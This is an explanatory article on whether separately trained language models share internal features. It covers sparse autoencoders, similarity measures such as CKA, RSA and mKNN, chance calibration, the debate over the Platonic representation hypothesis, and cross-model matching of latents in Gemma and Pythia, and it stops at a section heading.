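# Shared features across language models, and whether explanations transfer between agents built on different models

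## What is a feature, and what does it mean for two models to share one?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers train these models at different sizes and on different data, and each ends up with its own internal numbers, but separately trained models often come to represent similar concepts. Feature universality is the claim that they learn the same features, or at least corresponding ones. Researchers study this claim in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network computes by examining its insides. These explanations take a lot of work to find and usually come from one model at a time. The more of them that also hold in other models, the less of that work researchers have to repeat.

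### From text to activations

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Rent is due in March" might become five tokens, one per word. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, that goes from the bottom of the stack to the top. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

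$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention part uses the streams of the current and earlier tokens, which is how the vector at "March" can hold information about rent. The feed-forward part uses only the vector at the current position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

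Comparing two models at this level is difficult because their vectors can have different lengths. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with the larger Gemma 2 9B. The smaller model has 26 layers and a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide, while the larger has 42 layers and a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide.

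Even if two models do the same thing and their vectors have the same length, the 17th number in one need not have anything to do with the 17th number in the other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple argument for this using word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at the start of the computation. Multiplying all of them by an invertible matrix $M$, and building $M^{-1}$ into the weights that read them, can change every coordinate while leaving the model's outputs exactly as they were. Elhage and colleagues put the residual stream in the same class because nothing in the design makes its individual coordinates special.

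### Features as directions

Researchers therefore compare directions, meaning particular weighted mixtures of the coordinates. The best-known example comes from word embeddings that predate today's language models. In some of them, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. On this view, if features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ and have directions $W_1$ and $W_2$, the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$.

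Features are hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, allows arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, a property that humans understand, excludes anything a model discovers that we have no concept for. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron (a single unit of a layer), though they admitted that it is slightly circular. The circularity matters when comparing models, because a property that only one network ever picks up would not count as a feature, and universality would be partly true by definition. A looser definition avoids this by treating a feature as a property of the input that a model represents internally, usually as a direction in activation space. Experiments can then test whether other models represent it too.

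If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a stream of 2,304 numbers could hold at most 2,304 features. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in an $n$-dimensional space grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like weak activity in several others. This interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

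Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. They said it was very unclear how far such results carry over to real networks.

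Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and which interpretability researchers had already found. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It also describes a clean car detector in one layer whose signal is spread, in the next layer, over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Matching polysemantic neurons one by one between two models means comparing mixtures of features.

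### The sparse autoencoder

To separate the mixtures, researchers train a second network on the activations of the first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models, including the very small Pythia-70M. For an activation $x$, a standard form is

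$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, has its own encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. The encoder takes the dot product of this vector and the activation, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinearity $\sigma$, typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output $f(x)$ is a long list of latent strengths, most of which are zero.

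The second equation describes the decoder. Each latent also has a decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder scales each vector by the strength of its latent and adds the results to produce $\hat{x}$, its reconstruction of $x$. The full set of decoder directions is called the dictionary, and it is large. The SAEs that Lan and colleagues used for the Gemma models have 16,384 latents each.

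Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small:

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds up the latent strengths. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains that this sum approximates the number of active latents in a form that training can optimize, and that $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Some SAEs replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $K$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

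Here is a toy case with invented numbers. The residual stream is two numbers wide, and the dictionary has three latents: dates, with direction (1, 0); money, with direction (−0.6, 0.8); and walking, with direction (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, with a bias of −0.2 for each latent, and the decoder bias is zero. At the token "March" the activation is (2.0, 0.1). Multiplying it with the three directions gives 2.0, −1.12 and −1.28, and the bias lowers these to 1.8, −1.32 and −1.48. The ReLU leaves 1.8 for dates and zero for the other two. The decoder returns 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05, and with $\lambda$ = 0.1 the sparsity term is 0.18, so the loss at this token is 0.23. The whole sentence comes out like this:

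| Token | Activation | Dates | Money | Walking | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | (−1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | (−1.08, 1.44) | 0.04 |
| is | (0.0, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.01 |
| due | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | (0.08, 0.16) | 0.51 |
| in | (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.02 |
| March | (2.0, 0.1) | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | (1.8, 0) | 0.05 |

The row for "due" shows interference. Its activation is the sum of the dates and money directions, each at full strength (1). These directions point partly away from each other, so they partly cancel, and the autoencoder reads each feature at only 0.2. The same dictionary does well at "Rent" and "March", where only one feature is active.

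People add the names "dates", "money" and "walking" after training, by looking at the texts on which each latent fires. A latent is only an estimate of a feature. Different SAEs can learn partly different dictionaries, so a latent with no counterpart in another model may reflect the autoencoder rather than the model it was trained on.

### Four things that sharing a feature can mean

Researchers who report that two models share a feature may have any of four claims in mind, and the later ones demand more than the earlier ones:

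1. Detection: both models have units that fire on the same inputs.
2. Arrangement: the features stand in the same relations to each other in both models, for example in which ones lie close together.
3. Effect: strengthening or weakening the feature changes the output of both models in the same way.
4. Explanation: the same words describe the feature in both, and pass the same test of accuracy on each.

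Two models can have features that detect the same things but are arranged differently. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work that found features for the months of the year lying in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B. Now suppose two models, A and B, each have twelve latents, one per month, that fire on the same tokens. The twelve directions might form a circle in A, with December next to January, but lie along a line in B, with those two months at opposite ends. Comparing which tokens activate the latents would not reveal this difference.

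Suppose two models, A and B, both represent the months as a circle in their activations. We give each model the text "Two months after March is" and shift the activation from the March direction to the April direction. If A's answer changes from May to June, then A uses the circle to do the sum. B might have memorised the answers and retrieve them by another route. It would then still answer May, even though its circle has the same geometry as A's.

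Explanation can fail even after all of that has gone well. Say the candidate explanation is "the month of March", and B's latent also fires weakly on protest marches. In a test text full of dates, the two latents correlate almost perfectly, the circles line up and the shift to April has the same effect in both. A correlation can tolerate a few exceptions. The explanation is a statement about all texts, though, and it is wrong about B as soon as the subject turns to demonstrations. (A vaguer explanation, such as "something to do with dates", might survive in both models, and might even survive a difference in geometry. So the ranking of the four claims assumes an explanation specific enough to be wrong.)

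Olah and colleagues warned that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could be highly correlated and still be importantly different features, which is a reason to distrust detection on its own. Even within one model, it takes a separate experiment to show that a feature affects what the model does. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the tests that Anthropic researchers ran on a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature fired on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, and it reached its strongest activations only when the bridge was present in the input. Neither result showed that the model used the feature. The researchers had to intervene to show that, and when they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the Golden Gate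 Bridge.

Transfer between models can be uneven. Steering vectors are directions added to a model's activations to change what it does. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) took steering vectors meant to switch the language of a model's reply and transferred them between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The vectors for some languages transferred well and others poorly, with few in between.

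*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses a different set of distinctions. Two networks can have the same input-output behaviour, the same algorithm, the same information in their representations, or the same specialised components, and each of these is usually a matter of degree. The same is true of the four claims above. For example, two models can agree on detection for most features and on effect for only a few.

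### Where the idea comes from

This question predates large language models. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design on the same data, changing only the random initial weights. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. To test whether the networks had learned the same features, the researchers recorded every unit's activation over a large set of images and paired each unit in one network with its most correlated unit in another.

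In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Some features evidently form every time, while others appear in one network and have no single-unit counterpart in another. Li and colleagues suggested one reason for the poor matches: one network might use six units to represent the variety of human faces and another might use five, which leaves one unit unmatched even though both networks represent the same variety. Their evidence fits this explanation, since groups of units tended to span the same subspaces in different networks although the individual units did not match. The networks shared their design and all their training data, which made the test easy in one respect.

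Olah and colleagues generalized the idea in 2020, claiming that analogous features, and analogous circuits connecting them, form across models and tasks. This was the last of three claims they called speculative. They had seen curve detectors in four image architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), but they described their evidence as anecdotal and left open whether such simple visual features were the rule or the exception. The Platonic representation hypothesis is the stronger claim that models converge on one shared representation of the world.

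Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) introduced the distinction between strong and weak universality in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share common principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. To test these claims, they trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, for instance by finding the single shuffle of five objects that has the same result as two shuffles in a row. The networks solved the task by converting each element into a matrix, multiplying the matrices and reading off the answer. Every group has a fixed collection of basic matrix sets (its irreducible representations) that a network can use for this.

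The experiment is informative because the possible features are known in advance, so researchers can tell for certain whether two networks have learned the same one. Across seven groups and two architectures, all the networks used the matrix method, but which of the possible sets they used, and how many, varied between runs that differed only in their random start. Over 50 runs on the five-object shuffles, most networks used two sets, typically the same two, and some used more. Chughtai and colleagues took this as strong evidence for the weak form and against the strong form. Their evidence comes from tiny networks trained on algebra problems, and they did not test whether the result holds for larger models.

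The meanings of these terms have since shifted a little. For language models, weak universality now mostly means that many features correspond between models and some do not. Chen and colleagues use it this way when they find that small and large models share features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, limits strong universality to networks with similar tasks, data and training techniques. Two models from rival companies, whose training data may overlap only in part, meet those conditions loosely at best.

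### Why it matters

Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look up each new model's features in it. If universality were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Weaker forms of universality can still reduce computation. When Chen and colleagues initialized an SAE for a larger Pythia model from one already trained on a smaller model, the new SAE reached a high level of accuracy with 30% to 50% less computation.

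Suppose the agents in a system run on different base models, such as a planner on one company's model and a checker on another's. If the models' features correspond, one vocabulary can describe what both agents represent. Otherwise, an overseer needs a separate account of each agent, and a new one whenever someone swaps a model. The degree of correspondence needed depends on the use. For a head start in training, the features need only detect similar things and be arranged in roughly similar ways, because further training corrects the errors. To suppress a concept in every agent, an overseer also needs the features to have matching effects. A single description of the whole system relies on the explanation holding in each model.

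## How is similarity between two models measured, and what can inflate it?

To measure how similar two models are, researchers give both the same inputs and record each model's activations in a table with one row per input. The rows of the two tables correspond, but the columns don't, because each model has its own width and its own coordinates. A useful measure therefore has to ignore some differences between the tables. Different measures ignore different ones, which is one reason studies of the same models reach different conclusions.

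### Rotating and stretching

Suppose model A represents three features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. Model B has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, so its directions are (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1)/√2. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between each feature in A and its counterpart in B is 0, which makes the models look unrelated. But within both models, the cosine is 0 between the first and second features and 0.707 between the third feature and each of the other two.

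If we now stretch the first axis of A threefold, the vectors become (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1)/√2, and their cosines become 0, 0.949 and 0.316. The third feature used to lie halfway between the other two and now lies much closer to the first. An exact linear map still links the models, since we can undo the stretch and then rotate. Whether A and B still count as similar depends on the purpose. The linear map is enough to carry a direction from A to B, but the two models now differ in which features lie close together.

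Training alone can produce stretches like this. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of linear autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild their input using only linear maps. With plain gradient descent from random starts, none of the 48 pairs agreed closely on distances at any finite sample size. Pairs trained on at least 4,096 examples did agree reliably on a test that ignores differences an invertible linear map could remove. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the distances agree too. Some of the researchers' predictions failed on image networks, so we can't tell from these results how large such stretches are in a language model.

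### What each measure ignores

The most direct approach is to match units by correlation, as Li and colleagues did with image classifiers. We compute the correlation between the activations of each unit in A and each unit in B over the inputs. In one-to-one matching, each unit in B can be used only once, and we choose the pairing with the highest total correlation. In many-to-one matching, we pair each unit in A with its most correlated unit in B, even if that unit is already paired. Suppose A has twelve latents, one for each month, while B has a single latent for all months. One-to-one matching pairs one of A's latents with it and leaves eleven without a good match. Many-to-one matching pairs all twelve with it, although each correlation will be modest because B's latent also fires on the other eleven months. Neither method is affected by the order of the units or by how strongly each one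 fires overall. Both are affected by rotation, which mixes the units together, so they suit neurons and SAE latents better than the raw coordinates of the residual stream.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares models without matching their units. For each model, it computes how dissimilar every pair of inputs is, for example as 1 minus the cosine. It then measures how closely the two models agree on the ranking of those pairs. Rotation doesn't change the ranking, nor does any distortion that keeps the dissimilarities in order, but a stretch can. If we treat the three vectors in the example as activations for three inputs, RSA is 1 after the rotation and 0.87 after the stretch.

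Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted mixture of A's coordinates and the weighted mixture of B's that correlate most strongly over the inputs. It then finds a further pair of mixtures, uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. The score is typically the average of these correlations. Since the search covers all mixtures, no invertible linear map can change the result, and both the rotated and the stretched model score 1. SVCCA first discards the directions along which the activations vary little, which are assumed to be mostly noise, and then applies CCA. A strong enough stretch can change the SVCCA score by changing which directions are kept.

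Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is probably the measure that readers of this literature will meet most often. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two tables after subtracting the mean of each column. In its linear form,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator is large when coordinates of the two models rise and fall together, and the denominator makes 1 the highest possible score. Rotations and uniform scaling leave CKA unchanged. The stretch in the example lowers it, but only to 0.97.

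CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, so a high score can depend on very few of them. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that three directions carried 80% of the weight when they compared vision models with language models. Agreement between the two kinds of model was 83% to 92% as high as agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% as high when measured by RSA. A model that uses superposition may represent thousands of features, and most of them could differ from another model's without much effect on CKA.

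Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses less information. For each of $n$ inputs, it takes the $k$ inputs with the most similar activations in each model, and computes the share that the two lists have in common:

$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

The measure depends only on which features are neighbours. In the example, the third feature is the nearest neighbour of both the first and the second, before and after the stretch.

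| Measure | Ignores | Is affected by |
|---|---|---|
| Matching units by correlation | Order of the units, overall strength of each unit | Rotation |
| RSA | Rotation, uniform scaling, distortions that keep dissimilarities in order | Stretches that change that order |
| CCA | Every invertible linear map | Nonlinear distortion |
| SVCCA | Rotation, uniform scaling, low-variance directions | Stretches that change which directions vary most |
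| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | Stretching one axis, nonlinear distortion |
| Procrustes distance (what remains after the best-fitting rotation) | Rotation, reflection | Scaling, stretching |
| mKNN | Anything that keeps the nearest neighbours the same | Changes in which inputs are nearest |

Matching features by correlation tests whether they respond to the same inputs, while the other measures mostly test whether two models arrange their representations similarly. When applied to ordinary activations, none of these measures tests whether the representations affect the models' outputs in the same way, though researchers can also apply centered kernel alignment (CKA) to the directions that most influence a model's output.

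### Pairing text that two models cut differently

All of these measures need each row in one table to correspond to the same row in the other. Matching the rows takes some work for two language models because each has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. One tokenizer might keep "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9", so a later word that is the fifth token in one model could be the sixth in the other.

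A simple solution is to average the activations over a whole text, which gives one vector per text in each model. This blurs features that fire on single words. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, needed token-level pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, so they used a method called window expansion. It goes through both token sequences at once, skipping whitespace and special tokens:

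1. Compare the text of the next token in each model. If it is the same, pair the two activations and move on.
2. If it differs, add the following token to whichever side has the shorter text, and compare again. Here "1989" does not match "198", so the second side grows to "198" plus "9".
3. When the texts match, keep only the activation at the last token on each side, and pair those.

It makes sense to keep the last token because a model reading from left to right cannot use later text at any position. The activation at "9" can therefore hold information about the whole year, unlike the one at "198".

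The method reached the end of 992 out of 1,000 texts for Llama and Qwen. Seven of the eight failures were chats, and six involved special characters such as curly quotation marks. For a second pair of models, GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, it reached the end of 991. These figures show that the method can match up spans of text, but not that the paired activations hold the same information. Jiralerspong and Bricken say only that they hope the last token captures the whole span. They also excluded any activation whose norm was more than twice the median in its batch, because Qwen produced some with norms up to ten times the median, especially at the first token. A few vectors of that size could dominate a measure like CKA, which adds up squares.

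### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim based on such measures. It proposes that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, and even on different kinds of input are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. The paper argues that images and captions are like shadows of the same world, so a model that gets good enough at predicting either will have to represent that world.

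Huh and colleagues gave several reasons to expect this. They argued that the more tasks a model has to solve, the fewer representations can solve them all, and that a larger model is more likely to reach the best one. Their first evidence was a comparison of 78 vision models, in which those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to each other.

Their best-known experiment compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they compared its nearest neighbours in the vision model with its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, and measured how many matched. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision models, but the overlap was well short of complete. When Koepke and colleagues repeated the measurement for one vision model and one language model on the original 1,024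 examples, with $k = 10$ neighbours, they got 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten.

Huh and colleagues acknowledged that different senses may capture different information (touch conveys shape but not colour), which would limit how far models can converge. Their evidence also falls short of the claim that models converge on one representation, because two models that shared one would have the same distances between all inputs, and nearest-neighbour overlap measures only which inputs are close to each other.

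### Scores that arise by chance

Unrelated models can also get high scores when there are few inputs relative to the number of dimensions. With three inputs and two dimensions, each model's activations form a triangle, and a linear map plus a shift can turn any triangle into any other, unless one is flat. CCA therefore gives a perfect score for almost any two sets of three points. The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B is 3,584 numbers wide, so with 3,585 inputs or fewer, weighted sums of its coordinates, plus a constant, can generally reproduce any pattern over the inputs. Plain CCA would then find a perfect match with any other model.

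CKA has a milder version of this problem. If we pair the three points of B with the three stretched points of A in all six possible orders, the average CKA is 0.54, although only one of the orders is correct. Shi and colleagues give the chance average for $n$ inputs as

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A \, r_B}}{n-1}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective dimensions of the two models, roughly the number of directions over which their activations spread. Two unrelated models with effective dimensions of 200 would average about 0.20 on 1,024 inputs. The chance average for mKNN is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 with ten neighbours, whatever the width of the models.

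Larger models tend to be wider, and width alone can raise their similarity scores on centered kernel alignment (CKA), even if they have no more in common than smaller models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) calls this the width confounder.

They also identify a depth confounder. Researchers usually don't know in advance which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B that means 26 × 42 = 1,092 comparisons. The best of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, and deeper models give more chances. (Matching latents by correlation has the same weakness. If a latent were unrelated to all 16,384 latents in another model's dictionary, its best match over 1,000 tokens would still have a correlation of about 0.13 with bell-shaped activations, and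 it could be higher with sparse ones.)

### Which scores survive calibration?

The solution that Gröger and colleagues propose is to measure chance directly. They shuffle the inputs of one model so that each image goes with a random caption, compute the score, and repeat this many times (200 in their synthetic tests). The threshold $\tau$ is the value that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

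$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

Calibration rescales the raw similarity score so that anything below the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.29. If the raw score is the best over many layer pairs, the calibration repeats the whole search for each shuffle, so that the threshold accounts for high scores found by chance. On random data with no shared signal, raw scores rose with width and depth, while calibrated scores stayed at zero.

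They then repeated the Platonic experiment with 204 pairs of vision and language models, and calculated how strongly each similarity measure correlates with the language model's capability. After calibration, this correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. SVCCA also lost its upward trend. For mKNN, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Two related measures also kept their trends: cycle-kNN, which checks that neighbours point back to each other across the two models, and CKNNA, a variant of CKA restricted to pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both.

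The models matched on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. A version of CKA that focuses on very close inputs showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that models converge only on local neighbourhood relationships. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that matched on everything would also match on neighbours.

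This result is mostly about whether similarity increases with model size. Two models can be similar even if larger models aren't more similar, and a correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but still above zero. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, goes further, warning that the Platonic hypothesis could treat spurious correlation as genuine representation.

### Replies to the Aristotelian view

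Shi and colleagues argue that calibration can remove a real trend. They point out that the layer pair with the best match may not be the one with the highest chance score. When we calibrate the best score over all layers, the threshold follows the highest chance score anywhere in the two models. If larger models contain a layer with a very high effective dimension, the threshold can rise faster than the score, even if that layer isn't part of the best-matching pair.

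In tests on four families of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA, and from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1. In Pythia, where the raw score rose faster than the threshold, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. With the layers fixed in advance, either halfway up or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. A corrected form of CKA whose chance average is zero also kept its trend. I think this is good evidence that the loss of the CKA trend depends on the procedure, but much weaker evidence that models converge globally, because OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend.

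The neighbour evidence is also fragile. Shi and colleagues measured similarity halfway up the model in BLOOMZ. When they prepared the activations as the Platonic study had, by clipping extreme values and scaling each vector to the same length, both CKA and mKNN rose with model size. Without the clipping, both trends reversed, to −1.00 for CKA and −0.92 for mKNN.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing mKNN with CKA changes two things at once. mKNN is local and CKA is global, but mKNN also uses only which inputs are related, while CKA depends on numerical similarities. To separate these differences, they built a global measure that doesn't compare distances. It links all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the connected network with the shortest total length, and counts the links that two models share. After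 the same calibration, this overlap also increased with capability. When they required the lengths of the links to match as well, the trend flattened, and the same happened with nearest neighbours. They conclude that, both locally and globally, models converge much more on which inputs are related than on distances.

Their global measure, which uses minimum spanning trees, may mostly reflect local similarity. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, so most of the evidence from the trees repeats the evidence from nearest neighbours.

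Koepke and colleagues question whether even the neighbours agree in detail. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car might be any other vehicle, because there is nothing closer. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they increased the collection to 15 million examples, the overlap at ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable only when they set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection. On a collection of one million, the advantage of stronger language models also disappeared at ten neighbours and returned at 1%. Shi and colleagues agree that a larger collection with a fixed number of neighbours tests finer distinctions. So vision and language models seem to share broad categories, but there is little sign that they order the examples within those categories in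 the same way.

Pairs of language models score much higher on the same test. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs trained on the same kind of input, such as OpenLLaMA at 3B and 13B, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. The fine ordering of captions within a category was also largely the same across six language models from different families, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98. Shi and colleagues compared Pythia-410M models that differed only in their random seed and found that their overlap hardly changed as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 captions. All of these texts describe images, so they are a narrow sample of what a language model has to represent.

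## Do separately trained language models learn the same features?

Two models can represent the same texts as similar without having the same individual features, so researchers also compare single neurons or SAE latents and count how many have a close match in the other model. The easiest case is a pair of models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and often the order of the training data. Models of different sizes, generations and designs are harder cases, and comparing them shows how fast the share of matching features falls as models become less alike.

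### The same model trained twice

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares five versions of GPT-2 medium with the same design and training data but different random seeds. The researchers recorded every neuron's activation over 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four.

To get a baseline for chance matches, the researchers repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other models. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation was more than 0.5 above this baseline.

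Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, an open research model. The neurons that recurred usually did so in all the other models, and the best and worst of a universal neuron's four matches differed by only about 0.1 on average.

These shares are low partly because so many neurons are polysemantic. SAE latents match much better. In an early test in 2023 on two one-layer transformers with different seeds, the median latent in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. As Lan and colleagues point out, that test did not look at how the latents were arranged.

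*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found a similar figure for a deeper model, an average best correlation of 0.725 between two training runs of the 12-layer Pythia-160M. Two sets of sparse autoencoders trained on the same model reached only 0.806, so some of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders.

Latents that match in this way can still point in different directions. The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* examined pairs of transformers trained on the same task from different random initializations. The rotation relating each pair's features was about as far from the identity (no rotation) as a random rotation would be.

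### Two sizes from one family

Lan and colleagues went further and tested whether the matched latents are also arranged alike. For one layer of each model, their method works as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the activation of every latent at every token. For the Gemma models, they used 22,500 tokens of web text.
2. Pair the latents of the two SAEs by many-to-one matching.
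3. Discard the pairs that are unlikely to represent a shared concept. A pair goes if its latents fire most strongly on punctuation, spaces or line breaks, if their top five tokens have no word in common, if their correlation is below 0.1, or if several latents have the same partner.
4. Put the decoder vectors of the remaining latents into two tables, with paired latents in the same row, and compute SVCCA and RSA.
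5. Shuffle the pairing and compute the scores again, to see what random pairs would get.

Each row of these tables is a feature, whereas in most earlier studies each row was an input. A high score therefore means that latents that fire on the same tokens also have similarly arranged decoder vectors.

SVCCA between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B was 0.70, while random pairs scored 0.009. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairs scored below 0.001. Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to the same two models in *Semantic Convergence* and got similar results. Their highest SVCCA was 0.73, between layers 14 and 19, and their highest RSA was 0.22.

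RSA may be so much lower than SVCCA because the larger model has a stretched version of the smaller one's arrangement, which would lower RSA more. But RSA also seems to have a low ceiling in this setup. Lan and colleagues compared Gemma 1 2B with its instruction-tuned version (the same model after further training to follow requests), which should have nearly everything in common with it, and found an SVCCA of 0.84 but an RSA of only 0.25. This is possibly because most decoder vectors are close to perpendicular, which makes most of the distances between them nearly equal, so ranking those distances would mostly mean ranking noise. The RSA of 0.195 for two models of very different sizes looks less disappointing next to 0.25.

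The middle layers had the most similar arrangements in both studies. In the Gemma models, Son and colleagues found SVCCA scores of 0.64 to 0.71 across the middle layers, about 0.35 in the early layers, and an average of 0.374 for the last layer they examined in the larger model. Lan and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia, where layers 2 and 3 of the 70M model were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the 160M model. They suggest that early layers have too little content to compare and that late layers are too specialised.

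The layers whose latents have the most correlated activations aren't the ones whose latents are arranged most similarly. Son and colleagues found the highest average correlations between early layers (layer 2 of both models, and layer 6 of both) and between late ones (layers 22 and 39). Lan and colleagues found sets of latent pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA of only 0.03.

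Son and colleagues conclude that practitioners could build interpretability tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B model. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they didn't test whether matching latents have the same effect. The two models' residual streams also have different widths, so any tool that reads or adds a direction would need translating first.

### What the filters remove

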